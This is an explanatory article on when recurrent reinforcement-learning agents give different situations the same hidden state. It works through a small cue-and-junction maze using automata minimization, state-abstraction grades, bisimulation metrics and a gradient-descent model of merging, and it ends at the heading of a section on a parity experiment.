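# When a recurrent network treats different situations as the same: merged hidden states and what they show

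## Task states, hidden states and what it means to merge them

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act from rewards, these networks control agents whose sensors do not provide all the information they need to choose well, and the hidden state serves as memory. Training often leaves the network with the same or nearly the same hidden state after quite different situations, which are then said to have merged. Merged states interest researchers because they show which differences the network keeps and which it discards, and because the groups can look like concepts or parts of a model of the world. Whether they are either depends first on what "the same" means, and the phrase has at least four meanings here.

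### The agent in two equations

At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$, updates its hidden state $h_t$ and takes an action $a_t$:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t = g(h_t)$$

The function $f$ is the update and $g$ is the readout. The past affects the action only through $h_{t-1}$. In *Implementing Inductive Bias for Different Navigation Tasks Through Diverse RNN Attractrors*, Xu and Barak (2020) built a navigation agent in which $f$ takes a weighted sum of the old hidden state and the inputs, applies tanh, and blends the result with the old state. The readout is a linear map from 512 units to four values, one for each direction of movement, and the agent moves in the direction with the highest value.

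Many agents also receive their last action as an input. Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning*, compare several ways of including that action in the update. Here $o_t$ can stand for both the observation and the last action where that matters.

The vector $h_t$ has to contain everything that the network carries forward. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common recurrent design, stores information in memory cells behind output gates, and a closed gate hides a cell's content from the rest of the network. The hidden state of an LSTM therefore has to include the cells, because two situations may produce equal cell outputs while the cells themselves differ.

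The task state is the full condition of the environment at one step, including anything the agent cannot see. The observation is the part the agent receives, and the history is the sequence of observations and actions so far. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) describe how the hidden state $h_t$ is computed by starting from the network's initial vector and applying the update once for each item in the history. The hidden state is thus a function of the history alone, so two different task states with identical histories have identical hidden states.

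### A cue, a corridor and a junction

The running example is a very small maze. On the first step, at position 0, the agent receives a cue, L or R. It then walks through position 1 to a junction at position 2, where it must turn to the cued side. After the cue, it receives only "corridor" or "junction". A task state consists of the cued side and the position, so there are six: L0, L1, L2, R0, R1 and R2. The correct action is "forward" in L0, L1, R0 and R1, "left" in L2 and "right" in R2.

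This is a smaller version of the T-maze that Bakker introduced in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short Term Memory* (2001) to test memory over long gaps. His agent observed 011 or 110 at the start, 101 along the corridor and 010 at the junction, and received a reward of 4 for the correct turn and −0.1 for the wrong one. With an LSTM, it learned the task in all ten runs for corridors of up to 50 steps. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) includes a version of the maze in which two bits of the observation show the side, but only in the first cell. Lambrechts and colleagues count the maze's task states the same way as here, multiplying sides by positions, and get 102 for a corridor of length 50. A corridor of length 2 gives the six states above.

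A many-to-one map from task states to hidden states only partly describes merging. L0 and L1 can share a hidden vector because the agent should do the same thing in both: walk to the junction, then turn left. It doesn't need to count steps because the junction has its own observation. L1 and R1 can also share a vector if the update erases the cue, but then the agent can only guess at the junction. This kind of merger, which loses a distinction the agent needs, is called state aliasing.

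Conversely, one task state can have several hidden states. Suppose the agent waits for one step at position 1. Its history becomes "L, corridor, corridor" instead of "L, corridor", with a "wait" among the actions, but the task state is still L1. If each further "corridor" shifts the hidden state a little, as in a network that counts its steps, L1 has two hidden states, and more with further waiting. Bakker's agent could wait like this, with a penalty of 0.1 per step, and he reports that early in training its histories varied a great deal from episode to episode.

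Lambrechts and colleagues also use a maze in which the agent moves in a random direction with probability 0.3 at each step. One history can then fit several task states, because the corridor looks the same wherever the random move has put the agent. At most, a hidden state can then hold the probability of each task state given the history. This set of probabilities is called the belief state.

The relation from histories to hidden states is many-to-one, because each history yields exactly one vector and many histories may yield the same one. The relation between task states and hidden states is many-to-many, and a single network can both give different task states the same vector and give one task state several vectors. For example, a network that counts steps but has lost the cue gives L1 and R1 the same vector after the same number of steps, and gives L1 different vectors after different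 numbers of steps.

### Four senses of "the same"

Take identical vectors first. If two histories end in the same $h$, the readout gives the same action for both. Feed in the same next observation and $f$ returns the same new vector for both, so the next action agrees as well, and so on for as long as the inputs agree. On this ground van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, count two input sequences with the same hidden vector as one state. Identity therefore guarantees both the same action now and the same behaviour from now on. (For an agent that draws its actions at random, read "the same probabilities of actions", and for one that receives its last action as an input, the actions fed back have to agree too.)

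Vectors of hundreds of continuous numbers are rarely identical, so researchers treat them as merged if they lie within a set tolerance or fall in the same cluster. Unlike identical vectors, vectors merged this way can lead to different actions after the same inputs. For example, a network for the maze could have only two hidden numbers. The first is 0 after the cue, 1 after "corridor" and 2 after "junction". The second is +0.01 if the cue was L and −0.01 if it was R, and at the junction the readout depends only on its sign. The vectors for L1 and R1 are 0.02 apart but lead to opposite turns. The vectors for L0 and L1 are one unit apart but lead to the same actions under every sequence of "corridor" and "junction". Clustering by distance would wrongly merge L1 with R1 and wrongly separate L0 from L1.

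Real networks differ in the geometry of their hidden states. Xu and Barak pre-trained some networks to retain which wall they had last encountered, and found that the hidden state settled near one of four separate points, one for each wall. Clusters in these networks reflect the dynamics, which pull nearby vectors together. In networks pre-trained to track position, the hidden states spread smoothly over a surface, so the analyst would have to choose where to divide one cluster from the next.

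Requiring only that two states call for the same action now is a weaker condition still. L1 and R1 both call for "forward", and so do L0 and R0, but an agent that merged them for that reason would fail at the junction. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) quantifies the difference using a T-maze with $R$ possible cues and a network that learns to copy an expert. In the corridor, the observation alone determines the expert's current action, so the uncertainty about that action is zero bits, but the memory must still carry $\log_2 R$ bits the whole way, or one bit for two cues. The networks that passed the test for sufficient memory carried at least that much, which passing the test nearly requires. More informatively, most of them carried exactly $\log_2 R$ bits, while several held a further 0.1 to 0.5 bit that the behaviour did not need.

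Two hidden states behave the same from now on if they lead to the same action now and after every possible sequence of future observations. Their vectors can still differ, as L0 and L1 do in the two-number network. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a network to report whether the number of ones in a string is odd or even, which requires only two states. The network solved the task at every string length they tried, yet it formed far more than two hidden states, many of them redundant copies that behaved alike but had not merged during training. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, turned the memory of a network that plays the video game Pong into discrete codes and found between 373 and 383 of them in use. Three or four states were enough to reproduce its play with a perfect score. The number of codes depends partly on the encoder,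 but in these examples it exceeded the number of states needed. On one of their simpler tasks, the same network showed 13 codes with a narrow encoder and 28 with a wide one, and both sets shrank to two states.

People seem to do something similar. In *Neural representation of abstract task structure during generalization*, Vaidya, Jones and colleagues (2021) had participants learn the values of items in nine settings. The settings formed three groups, and each item had the same value in every setting within a group. Participants who learned a new item's value in one setting applied it to the others in that group, and those who were scanned did so with 96 per cent accuracy on the first trial. The model that best fitted their reaction times links each setting to its group but keeps the settings separate. A model that kept only the groups was not the best fit for any of the 16 scanned participants.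 Reaction times are indirect evidence about representation, but these suggest that participants linked the settings in a group without merging them.

Small differences in timing can determine whether two situations call for the same behaviour. In *Compact task representations as a normative model for higher-order brain activity*, Berger and Machens computed the smallest set of states for a task in which a mouse hears a tone, waits for a go signal and licks left or right. If the delay is fixed, the best policy starts to prepare the lick before the signal, so each moment of the delay has a different future and needs its own state. If the delay is random, the mouse has to wait for the signal before preparing, and all moments of the delay after the same tone merge into one state. L0 and L1 can merge because, as with the random delay, the agent does not have to prepare at a particular step. They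 could not merge if the agent had to slow down one step before the junction.

### Alike to the sensors, or merged by the network

In this maze, L1 and R1 produce the same observation whatever network is used. Their hidden states depend on the network, and they differ in one that does the task properly. L0 and L1 produce different observations, a cue and "corridor", but the network may still represent both with the same hidden vector.

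The two kinds of sameness also occur separately in larger tasks. Xu and Barak's agent moved around a square arena of 15 by 15 cells and received input only from the eight cells around it, so most places looked exactly alike. Even so, one could read the agent's position from the hidden states of the networks pre-trained on position. Bakker tested the opposite case by replacing two of the three digits of the corridor observation with fresh random numbers at every step, so that practically no two corridor observations matched. The recurrent networks learned the maze almost as well as before. Bakker measured success and not hidden states, so the result does not show whether the networks merged the noisy steps or kept the noise in some harmless form.

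### Moore machines and the test for a difference

Automata theory defines exactly what it means for behaviour to be the same. A Moore machine is a finite-state machine with a start state, a set of inputs, a rule that gives the next state for each state and input, and a fixed output for each state. For an agent, the inputs are observations and the outputs are actions, so the machine has the form of the two equations above, with a finite list of states in place of the vectors.

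Here is such a machine for the maze, with one state per task state. The table omits the start state because the machine leaves it for L0 or R0 as soon as the cue arrives. The machine would also work in a longer or shorter corridor.

| State | Action | Next, on "corridor" | Next, on "junction" |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | forward | L1 | L2 |
| L1 | forward | L1 | L2 |
| L2 | left | (end) | (end) |
| R0 | forward | R1 | R2 |
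| R1 | forward | R1 | R2 |
| R2 | right | (end) | (end) |

Minimization merges all states that behave alike and leaves the smallest machine with the same behaviour. The procedure in *Sequential Logic Simplification*, a University of Cambridge course page, first groups states with the same output into blocks, here {L0, L1, R0, R1}, {L2} and {R2}. It then splits blocks according to their transitions and repeats until nothing changes. On "junction", L0 and L1 go to L2 while R0 and R1 go to R2, so the large block splits into {L0, L1} and {R0, R1}. On "corridor", every state stays within its new block, and the procedure stops. The resulting machine has two "forward" states, one for each cue, and each returns to itself on "corridor". On "junction", {L0, L1} goes to a "left" state and {R0, R1} goes to a "right" state.

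A distinguishing sequence is a sequence of future inputs after which two states produce different outputs. For L1 and R1, the single input "junction" is enough. For L0 and R0, the sequence "corridor, junction", which occurs in the maze, is enough. L0 and L1 have no distinguishing sequence, so minimization merges them. Sapienza University of Rome's lecture slides *Automata minimization* define the same idea one step at a time, calling two states distinguishable if their outputs differ or if some input takes them to distinguishable states.

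Whether two states of a trained network are equivalent depends on which input sequences are considered. The small maze never presents "junction" directly after the cue, so a network trained there might do anything in response. If it turned right after "L, junction", that input would distinguish L0 from L1, even though the agent never encounters it in the maze. Berger and Machens compare only the observation sequences that occur in the task, and Koul and colleagues fill in their machine's transitions from recorded play. Both choices are sensible, but under either one, two states can count as equivalent even though an unfamiliar input would distinguish them.

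In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) point out that minimization can merge states that differ in meaning and so obscure how the machine works. Two of them were among the three researchers behind the Pong result. They start from the unminimized machine instead and apply gentler reductions that preserve the policy's main decision points. The maze is a small example of the problem. A network that counts its steps has separate vectors for L0 and L1. The four circles describe its behaviour correctly, but anyone who took them for a picture of the hidden state would wrongly conclude that the network has no record of position.

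## Which task states can share a hidden state without loss

Minimization reduced the six task states of the maze to four groups: {L0, L1}, {R0, R1}, {L2} and {R2}. Reinforcement learning has other rules for treating states as equivalent, and on the same six states these produce between three and six groups, depending on the rule. Most of these rules come from tasks where the agent sees the full state at every step. In such a task the agent can ignore the cue in the corridor and read it again at the junction, so a rule can safely merge states that an agent relying on memory would have to keep separate.

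To apply the rules, suppose the correct turn at the junction earns a reward of 1 and every other action earns 0. Either turn at the junction ends the episode, while turning in the corridor or choosing "forward" at the junction leaves the agent where it is. Each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth, so the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the agent sees its task state, including side and position, the maze is a Markov decision process (MDP), a task in which the current state and action determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state.

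The value $V^*(s)$ is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from state $s$ if it acts as well as possible. The action value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the agent first takes action $a$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. For the maze the action values are:

| State | forward | left | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, R0 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| L1, R1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
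| L2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| R2 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

### Grades of equivalence in a visible task

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, set out five grades of equivalence, which the same researchers restate in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. From strictest to loosest, two states may merge if they have:

- **the same model:** every action earns the same reward in both and leads to each group of states with the same probability, which makes them bisimilar;
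- **the same action values under every policy**, counting only policies that act alike within a group;
- **the same optimal action values:** $Q^*(s,a) = Q^*(t,a)$ for every action $a$;
- **the same optimal action, with the same value;**
- **the same optimal action**, whatever it is worth.

Each grade implies all those below it. States with the same model lead to the same future rewards, so any policy has the same value from both. This includes the best policy, so the states also have the same optimal action values, and therefore the same best action and the same value for that action. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the same order for the three best-known grades, which preserve the model, the action values and the policy's action, respectively. In general, none of the converse implications holds.

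In the maze, the loosest grade gives three groups. "Forward" is best in {L0, L1, R0, R1}, "left" in {L2} and "right" in {R2}. Requiring the same optimal action values gives four groups, which one can read off the rows of the table: {L0, R0}, {L1, R1}, {L2} and {R2}. L0 and L1 are now apart because the reward is one step closer from L1. L1 and R1 stay together because the agent, seeing its task state, will turn correctly from either. (Comparing only $V^*$ would merge L2 with R2 as well, since both are worth 1.)

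If states can be merged only when they have the same value under every policy, L1 and R1 must stay separate. A policy that always turns left at the junction has a value of 0.9 from L1 and 0 from R1. The same policy separates L0 from R0, and no two of the six states can be merged.

Here, keeping only the best action and its value gives the same four groups as keeping all the optimal action values, but the two can differ. Walsh and his co-authors describe a grid world with four state variables: X, Y, a colour and a counter. One action raises the colour and incurs a penalty that depends on the current colour. The optimal action values reflect that penalty, so preserving them requires keeping X, Y and the colour. The best action and its value depend only on X and Y, and the best action alone depends only on X.

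Keeping only X gives the smallest task, but Walsh and colleagues report that standard planning in it finds a policy that is suboptimal in the full grid world. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that grouping states by optimal action preserves an optimal policy. The two results are compatible because one can solve the full task first and then write the solution down on the groups, whereas solving the merged task from scratch may give a different answer. Suppose one action leads to a state worth 1, another leads to a state worth 10, and "forward" is the best action in both states. Merging these states hides the difference in their values, so planning from one step earlier gives no basis for preferring either action. When states are grouped by their optimal action values, or by any stricter grade, planning and Q-learning (a standard method that estimates action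 values from experience) both arrive at an optimal policy.

Planning in the maze works even at the loosest grade. If the merged corridor state is an equal average of its four members, "forward" has a value of about 0.82 and a turn about 0.74, so the planner still goes to the junction.

### Bisimilarity, exactly and by degrees

Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, gives the usual definition of bisimilarity, which comes from the theory of concurrent processes. A grouping of states is a bisimulation if any two states $s$ and $t$ in the same group satisfy

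$$R(s,a) = R(t,a), \qquad P(c \mid s,a) = P(c \mid t,a)$$

for every action $a$ and every group $c$. Here $R$ is the reward and $P(c \mid s,a)$ is the total probability of landing anywhere in $c$. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation puts them in the same group.

L2 and R2 are not bisimilar because "left" earns 1 in one and 0 in the other. L1 and R1 earn the same rewards, but "forward" takes them to L2 and R2, so they are not bisimilar either. The same reasoning then distinguishes L0 from R0. L0 and L1 are not bisimilar because "forward" leads to the corridor from L0 and to the junction from L1. This gives six groups. The argument works backwards from the junction, much as minimization does, but it compares rewards after every action, whereas minimization compares the policy's actions after every observation. Minimization merges L0 and L1 because they lead to the same behaviour,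 but bisimilarity distinguishes them because they are at different distances from the reward.

Exact bisimilarity is fragile. If one estimates the probabilities from data, two states will almost never match, and a tiny mismatch counts as much as a large one. The bisimulation metric replaces the yes-or-no relation with a distance:

$$d(s,t) = \max_a \Big( |R(s,a) - R(t,a)| + \gamma\, W_1(d)\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P(\cdot \mid t,a)\big) \Big)$$

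The term $W_1(d)$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least total cost of shifting probability from one distribution to the other, when moving it between two states costs their distance $d$. If every action has a single outcome, as in the maze, $W_1(d)$ is just the distance between the two next states. The definition refers to itself, but one can start with all distances at zero and apply the formula repeatedly until they settle. Bisimilar states have distance 0, and the distance limits how far optimal values can differ:

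$$|V^*(s) - V^*(t)| \le d(s,t)$$

In the maze, the first pass gives L2 and R2 a distance of 1, the second gives L1 and R1 a distance of 0.9, and the third gives L0 and R0 a distance of 0.81. The two states in each pair have the same optimal value. The distance between L0 and L1 is 1.629, although their optimal values differ by only 0.09. In all four cases, the distance is a valid but loose upper bound on the difference in optimal value.

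This happens partly because the maximum over actions includes actions that no sensible agent would take. Suppose the wrong turn now opens a trapdoor and gives a reward of −100. The optimal values do not change, since a good agent never turns that way, but "right" now gives −100 in L2 and 1 in R2, so the distance between the two states rises from 1 to 101. Castro calls the metric pessimistic for this reason and notes that the distance between states of equal optimal value can be arbitrarily large.

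His on-policy version fixes a policy $\pi$ and compares only what happens under it. It first averages over the policy's own choices,

$$R^\pi_s = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, R(s,a), \qquad P^\pi_s(c) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(c \mid s,a),$$

and then defines

$$d^\pi(s,t) = |R^\pi_s - R^\pi_t| + \gamma\, W_1(d^\pi)(P^\pi_s, P^\pi_t), \qquad |V^\pi(s) - V^\pi(t)| \le d^\pi(s,t).$$

An action that the policy never takes has weight $\pi(a \mid s) = 0$ in both sums. Its rewards and consequences drop out, so the trapdoor no longer affects any distance. The bound now covers the value of the policy $\pi$. Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021) point out in *MICo* that the original metric gives no such guarantee for an arbitrary policy, because a policy could act well in one state and badly in another even when the two are bisimilar and so at distance 0.

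The drawback is that the groups depend on the policy. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this with an endless chain of states and a related method, which weights errors by how often the policy visits each state. The whole chain can collapse into one state if the policy always moves right, but not if it always moves left. An agent that is still learning would therefore have to regroup its states as its policy changed.

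Under the optimal policy in the maze, L2 and R2 are at on-policy distance 0 because the agent earns 1 in both and the episode ends, although it turns left in one and right in the other. L1 and R1 then also have distance 0, as do L0 and R0, so the groups are {L0, R0}, {L1, R1} and {L2, R2}. Merging L2 and R2 loses nothing needed to predict the agent's reward, but the correct turn can't be determined from the group alone because the two states need opposite actions.

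Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, object to a similar case. In one state their policy chooses evenly between an action that earns 0 and one that earns 1. In the other state it does the same, except that a different action earns the 1. The average rewards match and the on-policy distance is 0, although the policy differs between the two states. Their revision draws an action $a$ in state $s$ and an action $b$ in state $t$ separately, and uses the average gap between the rewards:

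$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s),\; b \sim \pi(\cdot \mid t)}\, |R(s,a) - R(t,b)|$$

In their example this gap is ½ where the old one was 0, and the revised distance still bounds the difference in the policy's value. The revision does not help with L2 and R2, however, because the optimal policy in the maze involves no chance and both turns earn 1, so the gap stays at 0. A state can also now have a positive distance from itself, because two separate draws can differ even when $s$ and $t$ are the same state. A positive distance therefore no longer proves that two states differ.

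Another change from 2025 is a tighter limit on the error from merging states that are close but not bisimilar. Suppose each state takes on the rewards and transitions of a representative at bisimulation distance $\sigma$ or less. An earlier result limited the resulting error in optimal value to $2\sigma/(1-\gamma)$. In *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, Tao, Xu and You (2025) halve this limit to $\sigma/(1-\gamma)$ by measuring distances directly between the original task and its merged copy. If L1 stands in for R1 in the maze (without the trapdoor), $\sigma$ is 0.9 and the limit drops from 18 to 9. Neither limit is informative in so small a task, since no state is worth more than 1 and this merger changes no optimal value.

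### Relabelling the actions

The left and right halves of the maze are mirror images. L2 and R2 differ only in which turn is the correct one, and if one renamed the turns "correct" and "wrong", they would be the same state. An MDP homomorphism makes this exact. It maps a task to a smaller one using a function $f$ on states and, for each state $s$, a relabelling $g_s$ of the actions, such that

$$R(s,a) = \bar R\big(f(s), g_s(a)\big), \qquad \sum_{s' : f(s') = c} P(s' \mid s,a) = \bar P\big(c \mid f(s), g_s(a)\big),$$

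where the bars mark the smaller task and $c$ is any of its states. Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, built a theory of abstraction on such maps, drawing on the minimization of finite-state automata.

For the maze, $f$ keeps the position and drops the side. At L2, $g$ renames "left" as "correct turn", and at R2 it renames "right" as "correct turn". The smaller task has three states, which correspond to the groups {L0, R0}, {L1, R1} and {L2, R2}. The on-policy metric gave the same groups under the optimal policy. The agent can solve the smaller task and then undo the relabelling to get an optimal solution for the maze. To undo it, though, the agent has to know whether it is at L2 or R2.

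Bisimilarity is the special case in which every action keeps its name, so bisimilar states are also equivalent when relabelling is allowed. States that match after relabelling have the same optimal value, but their optimal actions can have different names. Equivalence under relabelling therefore does not fit into the order of the five grades, because the strictest grade implies it but it does not imply even the loosest.

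The version with distances, known as lax bisimulation, compares each action in one state with the closest-matching action in the other. Castro gives an example of two states that can each earn a reward of $K$ at every step, one by action $a$ and the other by action $b$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, both are worth $10K$. The ordinary metric puts them $10K$ apart because it compares actions by name, while the lax metric gives a distance of 0. Tao and colleagues extend the lax version to pairs of tasks with different sets of actions, and the tighter limit on merging error holds there too.

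### What a memory has to keep

In the original maze, the agent receives the cue only once. The observation at the junction is the same in L2 and R2, so any information that distinguishes them must already be in the hidden state.

This rules out the groups {L0, R0}, {L1, R1}, {L2} and {R2}, which were safe when the task state was visible. L1 and R1 would share a hidden state and both receive "junction", so the update would have to return two different results for identical inputs, which no network can do. Grouping by optimal action fails at the same point. With either grouping, the network would have to guess the turn, and its expected reward from the start would fall from 0.81 to 0.405. With the rewards in Bakker's maze, the average reward for the turn would be 1.95, compared with 4 for an agent that remembers.

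The groups that ignore left and right fail for another reason. A network can easily update them, since {L0, R0} leads to {L1, R1} and then to {L2, R2}. At the junction, however, its hidden state would record that it had arrived but not which way to turn.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s, supplies the criterion that memory needs. They were concerned with machines that accept or reject strings, but the idea carries over directly to machines that output actions. Let $A(x)$ be the action that the agent should take after the history $x$, and let $xw$ be that history followed by further inputs $w$. Two histories $x$ and $y$ may share a state exactly when

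$$A(xw) = A(yw) \quad \text{for every sequence } w \text{ of future inputs},$$

including the empty sequence. In other words, they may share a state when no distinguishing sequence exists.

The condition is necessary because identical hidden states lead to identical actions under the same inputs. If some $w$ required different actions in two merged task states, the network would get at least one of them wrong.

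The condition is also sufficient. Suppose $x$ and $y$ satisfy it, and both receive the same next observation $o$. If some sequence $w$ distinguished $xo$ from $yo$, then $o$ followed by $w$ would distinguish $x$ from $y$. So $xo$ and $yo$ satisfy the condition too, and their group depends only on the previous group and $o$. A machine with one state per group can therefore update its state without the earlier history, and because $w$ may be empty, each group has a single correct action. No memory with this behaviour can have fewer states than there are groups. Researchers have since built tests of sequence models on the same criterion.

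The grades for visible tasks lack this second property. Two states with equal optimal action values are worth the same now, but they may no longer belong together after the same observation. Behaviour-equivalence guarantees that they will, and it gives the four groups that minimization found. Neither condition implies the other, since L0 and L1 are behaviour-equivalent but differ in value, while L1 and R1 have the same values but are not behaviour-equivalent.

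| Rule for merging | Groups in the maze | Number | Enough for memory in this maze? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same optimal action | {L0, L1, R0, R1}, {L2}, {R2} | 3 | No, loses the cue |
| Same optimal action values | {L0, R0}, {L1, R1}, {L2}, {R2} | 4 | No, loses the cue |
| Same after relabelling left and right | {L0, R0}, {L1, R1}, {L2, R2} | 3 | No, loses the cue |
| Behaviour-equivalent | {L0, L1}, {R0, R1}, {L2}, {R2} | 4 | Yes |
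| Bisimilar | {L0}, {L1}, {L2}, {R0}, {R1}, {R2} | 6 | Yes, but also stores the position |

Two networks can merge task states into the same number of groups but group them quite differently. In this maze, a network with four hidden states might have kept the cue and dropped the position in the corridor, or the reverse.

How much the agent must remember also depends on what it still receives. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes an alternative to recurrence in which the agent receives its last few observations together. If it receives the last three, they still include the cue at position 2 of this maze, so the agent could have treated L1 and R1 alike one step earlier without harm. After one more corridor step, they would no longer include the cue. Zhang and colleagues also use a stack of recent video frames in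 place of the full state when they test their revised metric. Adding the metric to an existing agent improved that agent's scores on at least eight of nine control tasks, with three training runs per task. The state was more or less visible in these tests, so they don't show whether the metric would group the contents of a memory well.

*Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) applies the grades to whole histories instead of task states. The grade that requires only equal optimal action values still merges "L, corridor" with "R, corridor". This is harmless for a function that rereads the entire history at every step, because it can read the cue again at the junction. A recurrent network carries forward only its hidden state, so the merge loses the cue. The paper also describes a stricter grade that preserves the probabilities of future observations, which connects that grade to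 the belief state.

Even bisimilarity can be too loose for memory, because its definition covers rewards and transitions but not observations. In a modified maze, the cue is A or B, and a light at the junction comes on red or green at random. After A, red means left and green means right, and after B the meanings are reversed. With either cue, an agent in the corridor has an even chance of reaching a junction where left is rewarded and an even chance of reaching one where right is, so the two corridor states are bisimilar. But an agent that merges them in memory cannot tell from a red light which way to turn. The input "red" is therefore a distinguishing sequence, and the memory must keep the cue. If bisimilar states must also give the same observations, a red junction after A no longer matches a green junction after B, and the two corridor states are no longer bisimilar.

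## How training brings hidden states together

Trained recurrent networks give some different histories the same hidden vector, to within a small tolerance. The Myhill–Nerode condition determines which histories can share a hidden state without loss, but not whether training will merge them. A network with a hundred hidden units has room to keep every history apart, and merging two of them doesn't lower its error. Two points in a hundred dimensions are also very unlikely to coincide by chance. Van Rossem and Saxe attribute the merging to gradient descent, the usual training method, which changes the weights step by step in whatever direction lowers the error fastest.

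The main example is streaming parity, the task of reporting whether a string has an even number of ones (target 0) or an odd number (target 1). Suppose the network correctly outputs 0 after "11" but outputs 0.4 after "0110", where the target is also 0. The map from hidden vectors to outputs is continuous, so nearby vectors give similar outputs. If the vector for "0110" moves towards the one for "11", its output moves towards 0 and the error falls. Gradient descent can therefore pull the two vectors together even though the error does not depend directly on the distance between them. If the two strings had different targets, the same move would make the output worse.

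### Two hidden states under gradient descent

Van Rossem and Saxe model just two histories, with hidden vectors $h_1$ and $h_2$. The training data contain $N$ continuations of each history, and after continuation $i$ the targets are $y^*_{1,i}$ and $y^*_{2,i}$. A smooth map $y_i$ takes the hidden vector to the network's output at the end of that continuation. In the model, gradient descent adjusts the two vectors and the $N$ maps directly, rather than through the weights. In a real network all of these depend on the same weights, but van Rossem and Saxe assume that they can change almost independently if the network is large enough.

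They also assume that the same continuations follow both histories and that the vectors are close enough for each map to be nearly linear between them. The vectors move only directly towards or away from each other, and the error is the mean squared difference between outputs and targets.

The outcome depends on the squared distance between the vectors, $D = \lVert h_2 - h_1 \rVert^2$, and on how sensitive the outputs are to that distance:

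$$S = \frac{1}{D}\,\big\langle \lVert y_i(h_2) - y_i(h_1) \rVert^2 \big\rangle_i$$

The angle brackets stand for an average over the continuations. Both $D$ and $S$ change during training, but the model's equations imply that one combination of them stays constant:

$$A = D - K S, \qquad K = \frac{N \tau_y}{\tau_h}$$

Here $\tau_h$ and $\tau_y$ measure how slowly the hidden vectors and the maps learn. When training has finished, the outputs match the targets, so $S$ equals $T/D$, where $T$ is the average of $\lVert y^*_{2,i} - y^*_{1,i} \rVert^2$. Substituting this into the first equation gives a quadratic in $D$, and its solution is the final squared distance:

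$$D_{\text{final}} = \frac{A}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{A^2}{4} + K T}$$

If the targets differ after even one continuation, $T$ is positive and the vectors stay apart. If the targets always agree, $T$ is 0 and the final squared distance is the larger of $A$ and 0, so the two histories merge when $A < 0$.

Gradient descent can make two outputs agree by bringing the vectors together or by flattening the maps until the distance between the vectors no longer affects the output. It does both at once and stops when either is complete, and the sign of $A$ determines which finishes first. If $A$ is negative, the distance reaches zero while the maps still have some slope. If $A$ is positive, the maps go flat first, and the vectors stay apart even though they lead to identical outputs.

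For example, suppose $K$ is 1 and the vectors start 0.1 apart, so $D$ is 0.01. If $S$ is 0.04, then $A$ is −0.03 and the pair merges. If $S$ is 0.0025, then $A$ is 0.0075 and the pair ends up about 0.087 apart, barely closer than before. With that same $S$, raising $K$ to 5 makes $A$ negative, so the pair merges. $K$ grows with the number of continuations because training on every continuation moves the same two vectors, while each map learns only from its own continuation.

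### What makes a merger likely

At the start of training, $D$ and $S$ depend on the random initial weights. Let $G$ be the average factor by which one application of the update shrinks the distance between two hidden vectors. Small initial weights make $G$ less than 1. Van Rossem and Saxe take the initial $D$ to be roughly proportional to $G^m$, where $m$ is the length of the shorter history. They take $S$ to be roughly proportional to $G^n$, where $n$ is the length of the shortest continuation, because a difference between the vectors has to pass through the update $n$ more times before it affects the output. The requirement that $A$ be negative then becomes

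$$C < N \cdot G^{\,n-m}$$

The constant $C$ absorbs the learning speeds and the factors of proportionality. It depends on the architecture, and its value is unknown. If the data include a target for the history itself, the shortest continuation is empty, $n$ is 0 and the right-hand side is $N/G^m$. With $C$ set to 1,000 purely for illustration, the condition works out as follows:

| Continuations $N$ | Shrinkage $G$ | Length $m$ | $N/G^m$ | Can merge? |
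|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.1 | 2 | 700 | No |
| 15 | 0.1 | 2 | 1,500 | Yes, with more data |
| 7 | 0.05 | 2 | 2,800 | Yes, with smaller weights |
| 7 | 0.1 | 3 | 7,000 | Yes, with a longer history |

In practice $N$ and $m$ are not independent. If the data consist of all strings up to length 10, each extra symbol in a history roughly halves the number of continuations that fit within that limit. Longer histories then merge more easily only if $G$ is below one half. The initial weights in the parity experiment were a tenth of a standard scale, which should put $G$ well below one half.

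The targets need to agree only after continuations that occur in training, a weaker requirement than the Myhill–Nerode condition. Suppose a network learns to copy the correct actions in the maze, always with a corridor of the same length. The correct action after both "L" and "R, corridor" is "forward". In training, the next observation is always "corridor" after "L" and always "junction" after "R, corridor". Because no observation follows both histories, the network could give them the same vector and still make every turn correctly. But if the corridor were one step longer, "R, corridor, corridor" would lead to the vector for "L, corridor", and the agent would wrongly turn left at the junction.

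Van Rossem and Saxe do not expect training to bring together the hidden states of histories without matching continuations, so their model gives no reason to expect this merger. But the training data do not prevent it. Training on corridors of several lengths would prevent it, because "corridor, junction" could then follow either history and would require opposite turns in the two cases.

### The parity experiment

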